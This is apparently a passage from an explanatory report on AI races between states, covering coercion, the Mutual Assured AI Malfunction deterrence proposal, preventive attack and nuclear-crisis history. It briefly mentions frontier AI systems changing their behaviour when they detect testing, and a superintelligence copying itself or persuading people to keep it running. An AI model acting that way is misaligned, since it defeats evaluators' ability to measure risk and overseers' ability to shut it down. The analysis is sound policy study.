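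The fear of domination makes a rival more resolute. In the earlier invented example, the defender valued accepting limits on its AI project at −10 and disaster at −100, so its critical risk was 10 per cent. If it comes to believe that the limits would leave it at the coercer's mercy, and values them at −50, its critical risk rises to 50 per cent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that a state with a very powerful AI threatens everyone's survival if it loses control of the AI and its rivals' survival if it keeps control. Only loss of control is a shared disaster, and the coercer needs its rival to fear that disaster more than the consequences of giving in.

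To make such a threat believable, a government would have to persuade its rival that the government's own AI was unsafe. Most governments would be telling their citizens and allies that their AI was safe, and the rival would hear both messages.

The rival also has to see the danger grow. Kreps points out that progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Outsiders can follow chip purchases, energy use and the construction of data centres. Brundage thinks such signs are a promising start but limited, because a country may operate a data centre on someone else's territory, the same chips can serve many purposes, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. These signs show the size of a project but not how carefully its staff are working, so a satellite would not detect a decision to halve the testing time.

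A coercer could publish its test results to show the danger. But frontier AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues note, so the coercer's tests may not measure the risk.

Showing a rival how fast one is moving can also make it move faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which states know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know both their own and their rivals'. With openness, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In one calculation with high enmity (where losing is almost as bad as disaster), openness was safer than secrecy when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Late in a race, then, a coercer that reveals its speed to frighten a close rival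 may cause that rival to race recklessly too instead of conceding.

Secrecy has its own problems, as the Soviet Union found in the 1950s. In October 1957 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that he hoped the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete and give way to Soviet demands. The US Air Force did believe it was far behind, but the United States responded with a crash programme. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had been able to back up the boast. That is hard to establish from a single case, and Khrushchev was exaggerating his strength, not a shared danger. Still, he was trying to win concessions from an arms race,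 and his bluff sped up the American programme.

### Who sets the pace?

A government that uses AI development to coerce a rival must be able to speed it up, and to slow it down when the rival complies. In the United States, private companies build the most advanced AI. Brundage assumed that these companies would stay in the lead and generally cooperate with their governments, which would help them with security, subsidies and faster construction of data centres. He added that more kinds of crisis become possible if they don't cooperate. Kreps is less confident, because companies' timelines and incentives can differ from their governments', which weakens signalling. If a company hurries for commercial reasons, a foreign government may mistake this for pressure and look for a demand that nobody has made.

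Poor control makes a threat more frightening by adding uncertainty. But a government that can't restrain its own side can't keep the promise that goes with the threat, just as Montcalm couldn't at Fort William Henry. Acceleration may also spread from one company to others. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. A government that encouraged one company to hurry could therefore loosen standards across the industry, and it would later have to tighten them everywhere to deliver the slowdown it had promised.

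Full control would weaken the threat in a different way. If a coercer can stop at any time, its rival may wait for it to lose its nerve, as Schelling conceded. The ideal coercer would be able to restrain its companies only after the rival had complied. A legislature could in principle write such a rule by giving officials the power to slow AI development only once the rival had signed an agreement. But the rival would know that the legislature could repeal the rule as soon as it became frightened.

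### When making it is firing it

A nuclear power can build a weapon, threaten to use it, and leave it in its silo once the rival complies. Hunter Ash's argument for racing, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, implies that a government could not do the same with superintelligence. Ash does not fear losing control of AI, but he argues that for those who do, making AGI is "firing" it. If he is right, a rival faces little danger until the system exists, and after that nothing the rival does, including complying, can end the danger.

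But the danger of the act depends on choices a government makes over the months or years beforehand. Emery-Xu and colleagues let safety take any value from 0 to 1, and argue that states control the level of risk in a technology race much better than they control whether a war breaks out. They give the example of biological research, which could continue at a slower pace if governments banned most publication. Even careful work carries some risk. They cite a study of high-containment laboratories that found about one accidental infection for every 100 person-years of work.

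Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper, model the choice as a series of steps. The model works as follows:

- Two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see, and in each period it may advance by one level.
- In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. More capable versions are more likely to win.
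- Deploying the most capable version it can build exposes both states to a "full" risk of disaster. Deploying a version one level below carries a smaller "partial" risk. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs no risk.
- Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and disaster −1. The enmity *e* lies between 0 and 1, so disaster is always worse than losing.

In either model, a coercer can threaten to take the decisive step with little preparation. It can also promise to prepare more, and so launch more safely, if its rival complies early enough.

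However, the launch still takes place unless the bargain stops the project altogether. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* observes that American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A slower pace reduces the shared danger but not the fear of domination. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might enable countries to make binding commitments, which could help coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation. Such commitments would come too late for a bargain about how to reach AGI.

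Slowing down also leaves existing systems in place. A superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running, so Rendall and colleagues conclude that the only chance to stop one is before it does either. Weaker systems are easier to switch off, but their owner may want to keep using them, and thieves may have copies. Brundage cites RAND specialists who found that leading companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. A stolen model could keep running in a country that was not part of the bargain.

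Models that already exist can cancel the safety gained by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that an immediate launch carries a 25 per cent risk of disaster and a careful launch two years later carries 5 per cent. If the models already built during the sprint add a 1 per cent risk in each month of waiting, the total risk of the careful route is 1 − 0.99²⁴ × 0.95, or about 25.4 per cent, and the rival would gain no safety by complying. If they add only 0.1 per cent a month, the total is about 7.3 per cent, and complying is much safer than launching immediately. A coercer therefore has to make its threat before it builds models too dangerous to leave idle.

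Extra safety work can also fail to reduce the danger to the rival. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with low enmity, the states can avoid deploying their most capable versions if the full risk is above about 20 per cent. While one is ahead, both wait, and if they draw level, they use a version they understand better. If research cuts the full risk to below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most capable version they have, and the overall probability of disaster jumps, an effect the researchers call risk compensation. When enmity is higher, states are more likely to be deploying their riskiest versions already. If they are, making those versions safer reduces the danger. Two great powers in a bitter race would probably be closer to that situation.

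### Who is readier to bear the danger?

Many governments could convince themselves that a large risk was worth taking. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes hypothetical military leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of human extinction if they automate their weapons further and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they do not. If automation removed the risk of defeat, they would go ahead unless they thought extinction was more than 9.9 times as bad as losing the war (0.99 ÷ 0.10). But a coercer needs to seem more willing than its rival to take the risk, so neither side gains anything if both reason this way.

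The type of government could make a difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies fear a technological disaster more than autocracies do, but this is a guess based on democracies' tendency to take more care to avoid casualties in war, which is a different kind of danger. In their model, a democracy chooses a lower level of safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to neglect safety. The autocracy's weaker fear of disaster therefore leads the democracy to take more risk and wins no concession. But the model gives states no way to concede, so it can't rule out that a frightened democracy would rather give way.

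### Leader or laggard?

A state that is behind may have the stronger hand because it loses less in a reckless race. To see when its threat is believable, take a simplified version of Stafford and colleagues' model in which the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. Suppose it makes one attempt to deploy what it has. The attempt ends the race with probability *v*, of which a part, *d*, is the probability of disaster and the rest is the probability of winning. If the attempt fails harmlessly, the laggard loses anyway. Waiting is worth −*e* and the attempt is worth −*d* − (1 − *v*)*e*, so the laggard should take the gamble if

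*d* < *ve*

| Enmity (*e*) | Chance that the attempt ends the race (*v*) | Highest risk of disaster the laggard accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% |

A laggard will accept a high risk only if it is both hostile and capable, and this pattern also holds in the full model. A very hostile laggard with a decent chance of winning at its current level of capability cuts corners. If it catches up, the overall risk falls, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. A weaker or less hostile laggard doesn't cut corners until it has drawn level, so the risk rises as it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating.

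Such a laggard's threat is easy to believe, since it would rather gamble than lose, whereas the leader could have won safely by waiting. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race can harm the leader much more than the laggard. If the race is completely decisive and both states know the gap between their capabilities, Δ, the leader wins with a safety level equal to the smaller of Δ/*e* and 1, where *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the safety level is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. On a scale where winning is worth 1 and disaster 0, the race is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.05 to the laggard. If the laggard dropped out, the leader could take full precautions, and these values would rise to 1 and 0.1. By staying in, the laggard loses 0.05 and the leader loses 0.5, so the leader should be willing to give up a good deal to get the laggard to leave.

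That last step is an inference, because neither model includes bargaining. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to treat such a race as a negotiation over how to divide the gains, given how much power the winner might get. Stafford and colleagues found that a leader may instead respond by deploying a riskier version itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The leader can also try to pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up, which is often when the overall risk is lowest.

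The leading state might prefer a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between the states is neither too large nor too small. The laggard benefits from the danger it could create without having to threaten anyone.

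The leader's own leverage comes from the laggard's fear of domination, a risk the leader doesn't share. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research. A laggard that believed this might settle early to get better terms, but one that feared domination enough might prefer to gamble.

### A threat that nobody seems to have analysed

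No author appears to have worked through an explicit threat by a government to build or release unsafe AI unless its rival gives way. The rival has good reason to doubt a threat to release a system known to be dangerous, because release is a deliberate act that would also harm the state responsible. The threat to capsize the rowing boat is doubtful for the same reason. A threat to keep building in haste is closer to Schelling's idea of brinkmanship, because hasty building leaves the outcome to chance.

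*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the nearest published proposal, suggests that states could demand transparency from each other's AI projects and use their ability to sabotage those projects as leverage. States might make inspection easier to accept by having an AI examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied. A government that demanded transparency in this way would be threatening its rival's project, and would not need to run a dangerous project of its own.

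## What if the rival answers with sabotage or attack?

A rival under pressure to concede can instead try to end the race by force. It may do so even if it expects the racing state to keep full control of its AI, because it fears how that state would use the AI. An AI race therefore risks both war and loss of control over AI, and a government that speeds up to win concessions increases both risks.

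### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than another. Even if it promises not to exploit its new strength, nothing will hold it to that promise once the balance has shifted. The weaker state may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. Fearon called this a commitment problem in the same 1995 article that explained how private information can lead to war. It can cause war even if neither side is bluffing or misinformed.

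A simplified version of the argument has two states dividing something worth 1. The declining state cares about the present with weight 1 − δ and about the future with weight δ. It would win a war today with probability *p* and a later war with probability *q*, and any war costs it *c*. Fighting now is worth *p* − *c*. If it waits, the rising state can at best give it everything today, and will later offer only what it could get by fighting. It should attack if

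*p* − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ(*q* − *c*)

where *q* − *c* counts as zero if it is negative. The table uses invented values, with *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

| Chance of winning later (*q*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Attack now | Wait (at best) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 | Wait |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Attack |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Wait |

In the second row, even the most generous offer today cannot make up for what the declining state expects to lose later. In the third row, war would do that state so much damage that it accepts its decline. An attack on an AI project may be more tempting than the table shows, because the attacker only has to delay the project, not win a war, and may be able to do so with little loss to itself.

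Scholars call an attack of this kind preventive, because the attacker fights now in the expectation that it would be worse off fighting later. Preemption, in the strict sense, means striking just before an enemy strikes. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

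### The case for racing is also a case for attacking

Some Americans favour racing because they believe superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same belief gives a rival good reason to attack. To be decisive against a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to undermine that power's ability to retaliate. China or Russia would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and would have to stop it before it was finished. An all-out attack would be suicidal, but a limited one, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, might seem containable, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear war. The attacker would weigh the risk of escalation against what it saw as a permanent loss of security.

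Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of great-power war only under one of three conditions:

- **Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do.** But then they aren't racing, and the state has no need to race against them.
- **It can hide its progress.** This is unlikely, because such a large project leaves too many visible signs.
- **Its rivals expect to win.** This requires a very close race, which leaves no time for extra safety work.

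The leader gains little by racing if rivals can steal the project's results, but rivals who can't steal them have more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman address people who already accept the argument's premises, and do not defend those premises themselves. The argument does not apply to a state that wants AI mainly for economic growth and expects its rivals to keep up. It also depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress is gradual, rivals can catch up and nobody gains a decisive advantage, but if it is very sudden, they may not notice in time to attack.

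Katzke and Futerman illustrate their "trust dilemma", or stag hunt, with payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint and 1 each for a joint race. They seem to have printed the other two payoffs the wrong way round. In their table, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 2, so it should hold back whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma. If the lone racer instead gets 2 and its rival gets 0, the game matches their description, and each state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will. This threshold is low because joint restraint has a much higher payoff than a race.

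### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of such attacks. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, defines it as a regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Rivals could resort to sabotage because they fear being dominated or because they fear that the state will lose control of its AI.

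The proposed responses form an escalation ladder:

1. Spying on the rival's project.
2. Covert sabotage that slows the project or spoils its results.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt by other means. They also think protecting these projects is impractical. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and could bring a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees would remain a problem afterwards.

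"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default, because states need only recognize that they are vulnerable. MAIM could delay superintelligence without a treaty. The paper expresses little faith in a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the pause and neither side could be sure that the other had stopped.

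Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states must work to keep MAIM stable. In their view, each side must know what the other would do at each stage of escalation, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Governments should also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and place large data centres far from cities. They should agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that run consumer services. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept verification, which could eventually replace that threat.

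### The racer faces the demand

Under MAIM, a state that sped up AI development to extract a concession would itself face a demand to stop, backed by its rival's threat to disable the project. This is deterrence in principle, because the rival is telling the state not to bid for dominance, but in practice it may be compellence, like most demands to slow down.

The rival's threats become less credible as they escalate from covert sabotage to missile strikes. Covert sabotage may do the rival little harm and remove something it fears, so it can credibly threaten sabotage without relying on a shared risk of disaster. Missile strikes on another nuclear power could start a war that destroys both sides. A rival that threatens them is therefore practicing brinkmanship itself, with a shared risk of war in place of a shared risk from AI.

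The coercer's own demand affects how tempting an attack is. In the earlier invented example, the defender valued accepting limits on its AI project at −10 and disaster at −100. Suppose it can also try sabotage, which leads to a war worth −100 with probability *r*. If there is no war, sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of ending the threat and restoring the status quo, worth 0. If it fails, the defender accepts the limits. Sabotage is better than conceding immediately if

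−100*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.3 × (−10) > −10

or if the risk of war is below about 7 per cent. If the defender fears that the limits would leave it open to domination and values them at −50, it will prefer sabotage at any risk of war up to about 41 per cent. A harsh demand therefore makes an attack more likely, as does anything that leads the defender to expect further demands.

A coercer must convince its rival that the race is dangerous, but this also gives the rival a stronger motive to attack. Evidence of where and how fast the coercer is working may help the rival do so.

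### Would China attack, and would the United States stop?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, an American AI policy institute, divides the argument for MAIM into three premises and estimates how likely each is to be true. He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is considering an attack, but notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
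|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Delaney multiplies these to get a probability of about 25 per cent that MAIM will restrain the United States. He leaves open whether MAIM would be desirable.

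The first premise assumes that a small lead in AI could grow quickly. Delaney thinks China would probably see this coming, because it spies effectively on American companies and the process would take months or years. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China might also trust its nuclear weapons to protect it.

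The second premise depends heavily on the commitment problem. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise made now that would bind the United States after it had gained a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could build AI systems that refused to help overthrow foreign governments and blocked the creation of systems without this safeguard, but it may not want to constrain itself so tightly. China might still hold back because it fears retaliation or expects to catch up by stealing American models. Even a dominant United States might find it more profitable to trade with China than to crush it.

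The third premise concerns American resolve. Delaney thinks that most Americans care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But American leaders could see backing down as weakness. They might also continue the work in better-protected data centres, or dismiss Chinese threats because many of China's past "final warnings" had little consequence.

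Delaney's estimates are personal judgements. The first two premises together have a probability of 42 per cent, which implies, although he does not say so, about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The calculation also leaves out the best outcome for deterrence, in which the United States expects an attack and never visibly races. The premises also affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it thinks the United States will fight.

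Whether MAIM would be desirable depends partly on values. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the worst outcome will want to avoid attacks on AI projects, while someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long delay may accept some risk of war to get that delay. Delaney shows that these views lead to opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM would leave data centres somewhat open to spying and cyberattack, so that a rival wouldn't need to use missiles, while a supporter of racing would protect them and threaten severe retaliation.

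### No clear moment to strike

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique of MAIM, and Mazarr has since restated their objections. The first is that neither great power could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest against a crippling military strike, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely mainly on sabotage, which would only need to delay one leading project.

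It is also unclear when a state should attack. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, whereas AI improves in small steps, and a state could keep each step too small to provoke a response. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, finds that MAIM does not yet meet the usual requirements of deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that mutual sabotage would keep states from racing.

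Delaney gives two replies to this objection. The first is that a vague red line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. The second is that a state can reveal its limits by escalating slowly, which leaves time to negotiate. Both replies work better for sabotage than for war. Small acts of sabotage may show that a rival is worried without showing how far it would go.

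Poor intelligence makes the decision harder still. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than MAIM's authors acknowledge. Even fairly good intelligence could mislead. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive advantage, and that a state's intelligence service would detect this 80 per cent of the time but would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of harmless cases. After an alarm, the probability that the danger is real is

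(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong seven times in ten. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 81 per cent of alarms would be correct. MAIM therefore depends on inspections, at least for any response as serious as a military strike. However, states that trust each other enough to allow inspections may need MAIM less.

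The RAND critics also fear that the threat of attack could speed up the race. If a superintelligence could protect its owner from attack, a state would be safe once it had one. It would therefore have reason to hurry and hide its work, and its rival would have reason to strike early. The critics predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's projects for signs of a breakthrough. Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is misleading. Mutual assured destruction was stable because both sides could still retaliate after a first strike, whereas under MAIM each side threatens to strike first. He would prefer that both sides promise not to attack each other's AI and make their societies more resilient.

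In a September 2025 reply to critics, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja rejected the RAND critics' description of sabotage threats as unilateral and coercive. They said it fits the state bidding for total power, and that a rival threatening to sabotage the bid is defending itself. They also argued that Chinese analysts probably understand AI's strategic importance as well as American analysts do, and that norms will adapt. These arguments help explain why a state might threaten sabotage and consider it justified, but not when it should act. The target could also sincerely see its own project as defensive, and would then treat the sabotage as aggression and might retaliate.

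### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The fear of domination depends on whether AGI could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. Fearon argues in his 2025 essay for Perry World House and RAND that AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to do so. To escape mutual vulnerability, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

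A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole attack would work only about 37 per cent of the time. Even brilliant planning would not remove the chance of mechanical failure, and the defender could add decoys or move its weapons at random. A cyberattack might disable the weapons' communications, but probably only temporarily, and the defender could isolate its most important systems from outside networks.

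A perfect defence would be even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country facing strong missile defences could deliver its weapons in other ways. Fearon mentions undersea drones and devices smuggled into the enemy's territory in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Surviving nuclear weapons would also protect a state from much of an AGI owner's economic power. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States could not safely invade it and has had no noticeable success coercing it to give up its weapons. Like Powell, Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. A state without AGI could still outbid an AGI owner if it cared more about the issue.

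If Fearon is right, states have less to gain from winning the race and less to fear from losing it. In the simplified model of preventive war, waiting becomes more attractive because nuclear weapons keep war highly destructive and help a declining state resist later demands. Katzke and Futerman's argument loses its force, because it assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. A racing state would also find it harder to use the fear of domination as leverage.

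Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he points out. He assumes that the threatened state prepares its forces properly, and he admits that AGI could set off a dangerous arms race if existing forces became more vulnerable. He also concedes that he would have no answer to an AGI that could control people's minds. He offers no considered view on AI systems that act on their own and threaten security. A rival that feared that a reckless project would lose control of its AI would therefore still have a reason to sabotage the project, even if it was confident that its nuclear weapons would protect it from the project's owner.

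### Beliefs can still cause an attack

Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller, in another essay for Perry World House and RAND, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how soon it will arrive or what it will do. A government could launch a preventive attack because it wrongly expected its rival to gain the ability to disarm it in a first strike. Mueller cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly if they expected to lose the race decisively.

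Mueller does not consider an attack inevitable. Chinese leaders might let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results, expecting to put them to better use. Deterrence also often works, and leaders tend to avoid wars they know are very risky. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, which seem safer but can lead to larger conflicts. He sets out three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects.

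A state can make an attack less likely to succeed by defending, hiding or hardening its facilities, or by spreading the work over many sites so that losing one matters less. These measures do not depend on threats, but the state must pay for them in advance, and they may slow its AI work. An attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected. The state could instead preempt an attack by destroying the rival's means of carrying it out, but this could start the war it wants to avoid.

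A state can try to deter sabotage or attack by threatening to retaliate. Threatening only the rival's AI projects may not be enough, because a rival that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own projects in exchange for damage to the leader's. A threat to answer a minor attack with much greater harm is harder to believe. A state also cannot retaliate for covert sabotage unless it knows who was responsible.

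A state can try to discourage sabotage or attack by reassuring and rewarding its rival. For instance, it can share technology, open its AI project to inspection or deliberately leave the project vulnerable. But the rival will trust actions more than words, and a government that is racing hard will struggle to appear harmless. It can also withdraw rewards later.

These approaches can conflict. A state cannot protect its data centres as well as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also strengthen a potential attacker. Mueller notes that a state can make retaliation seem more likely by placing facilities near civilians, whereas the MAIM proposal calls for building them far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate.

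Mueller favours measures that protect a state without threatening anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways of identifying attackers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a fuller plan on the resilience of the AI industry. If a project is resilient, a rival has less reason to expect sabotage to work. But resilience also makes the project harder to stop later, so a rival that fears domination, and not just defeat in a commercial race, could be tempted to attack before the protection is complete.

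Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate how much AGI will strengthen its armed forces or its ability to coerce others. The American government may find this difficult, because AI companies have good reason to make large claims when seeking investors. A government that wanted to use the race for coercion would also be tempted to make such claims, since they might help persuade a rival that it was losing. But a rival that believed them could decide to attack while it still had the chance.

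## What do past crises and simulations show?

No crisis of AI brinkmanship has been recorded, so evidence about how one would unfold is indirect. Nuclear crises show how leaders behaved when they believed a shared disaster was possible, but there have been few of them, and the danger came from weapons that governments could leave unused. Statistical studies look for patterns across many disputes, but governments choose which disputes to enter, which can bias the results. Researchers can run simulations with AI models repeatedly under different rules, but a war would not harm the models. Human wargames test how people respond to an AI scenario, but the players know that their decisions won't kill anyone.

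### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and on 14 October an American spy plane photographed the launch sites. President Kennedy revealed the discovery on television on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw the missiles. This was compellence, because the Soviet Union had to undo something it had already done. But the demand was limited, since Kennedy did not insist that Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, give up power or break with Moscow.

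Both governments took steps that made war more likely without starting one. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to keep further weapons out of Cuba. The United States massed troops for an invasion. Its bomber command went to the alert level just below nuclear war and kept armed aircraft in the air around the clock. Soviet crews hurried to get the missiles ready to fire. The blockade could not remove missiles already in Cuba, so it pressured Khrushchev mainly through what might happen next.

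Neither leader controlled much of what did happen next. On 27 October alone:

- Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, without permission from Moscow.
- Another U-2, on a flight to the Arctic, lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it.
- American warships dropped small charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo on board. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing until a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. Historians disagree about how close he came.

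The American government also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Kennedy's advisers had expected to attack the responsible missile battery if the Soviets shot down a plane, but when the Soviets did, Kennedy decided to hold off. The accident still left the response to a human decision, as Pauly and McDermott's theory would predict.

The crisis ended with concessions on both sides. In a private letter on 26 October, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy replied to the first offer and said nothing in public about Turkey. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within a few months, as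 long as Moscow kept this part of the deal secret. He also said Washington needed an answer the following day. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October, and the Jupiters left Turkey by April 1963.

Schelling thought a compellent threat needs a deadline, a clear limit to the demand, and some assurance about what would follow. The American offer had all three, and it also gave Khrushchev something in return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war would have meant a loss of 100 for him and withdrawing the missiles for nothing a loss of 10. His critical risk was then 10 per cent. If the promise not to invade and the removal of the Jupiters were together worth 4 to him, his loss from withdrawing fell to 6 and his critical risk to 6 per cent. A coercer that offers something in return can therefore get its way at lower risk.

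Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that the president later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. By the critical-risk formula, a leader should accept a one-in-three risk only if disaster is at most three times as bad as conceding, with both measured against winning. Kennedy is unlikely to have thought nuclear war was at most three times as bad as leaving some missiles in Cuba. He may have judged the risk to be that high only afterwards. His secret offer on Turkey also suggests that he was looking for a way to end the risk.

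Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis. The American government hid this concession for years, so the public version of the crisis was that Kennedy had stood firm and Khrushchev had backed down. A government that learned from that version would expect too much from brinkmanship.

An AI crisis would differ from the Cuban missile crisis in at least two ways that make a settlement harder. In 1962, American planes could photograph crews taking the launch sites apart and ships carrying the missiles away, but photographs could not show whether a country had slowed its AI research. Both leaders in 1962 also knew what nuclear weapons do to a city, whereas two governments in an AI race might not even agree that a shared danger exists.

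### Do nuclear states get more from their threats?

A single crisis cannot show whether nuclear weapons generally help states coerce other states. Two articles in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* cover many crises and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for other states. Nuclear states may make harder demands, which could explain the gap. But even after allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons make threats more likely to succeed.

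In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear states. He found 20 and divided them into 52 pairings of one state and one opponent. States with the larger arsenal achieved their aims a little over half the time, and states with the smaller arsenal less than a fifth of the time. Kroenig uses brinkmanship theory to explain this, arguing that a state with many more warheads can bear more risk because it would expect to suffer less in a nuclear war than its opponent.

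| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 compellent threats | 52 pairings from 20 crises |
| States | With and without nuclear weapons | Only with nuclear weapons |
| Advantage tested | Having nuclear weapons | Having more of them than the opponent |
| Success | The target gives in without much use of force | The state achieves its basic aims |

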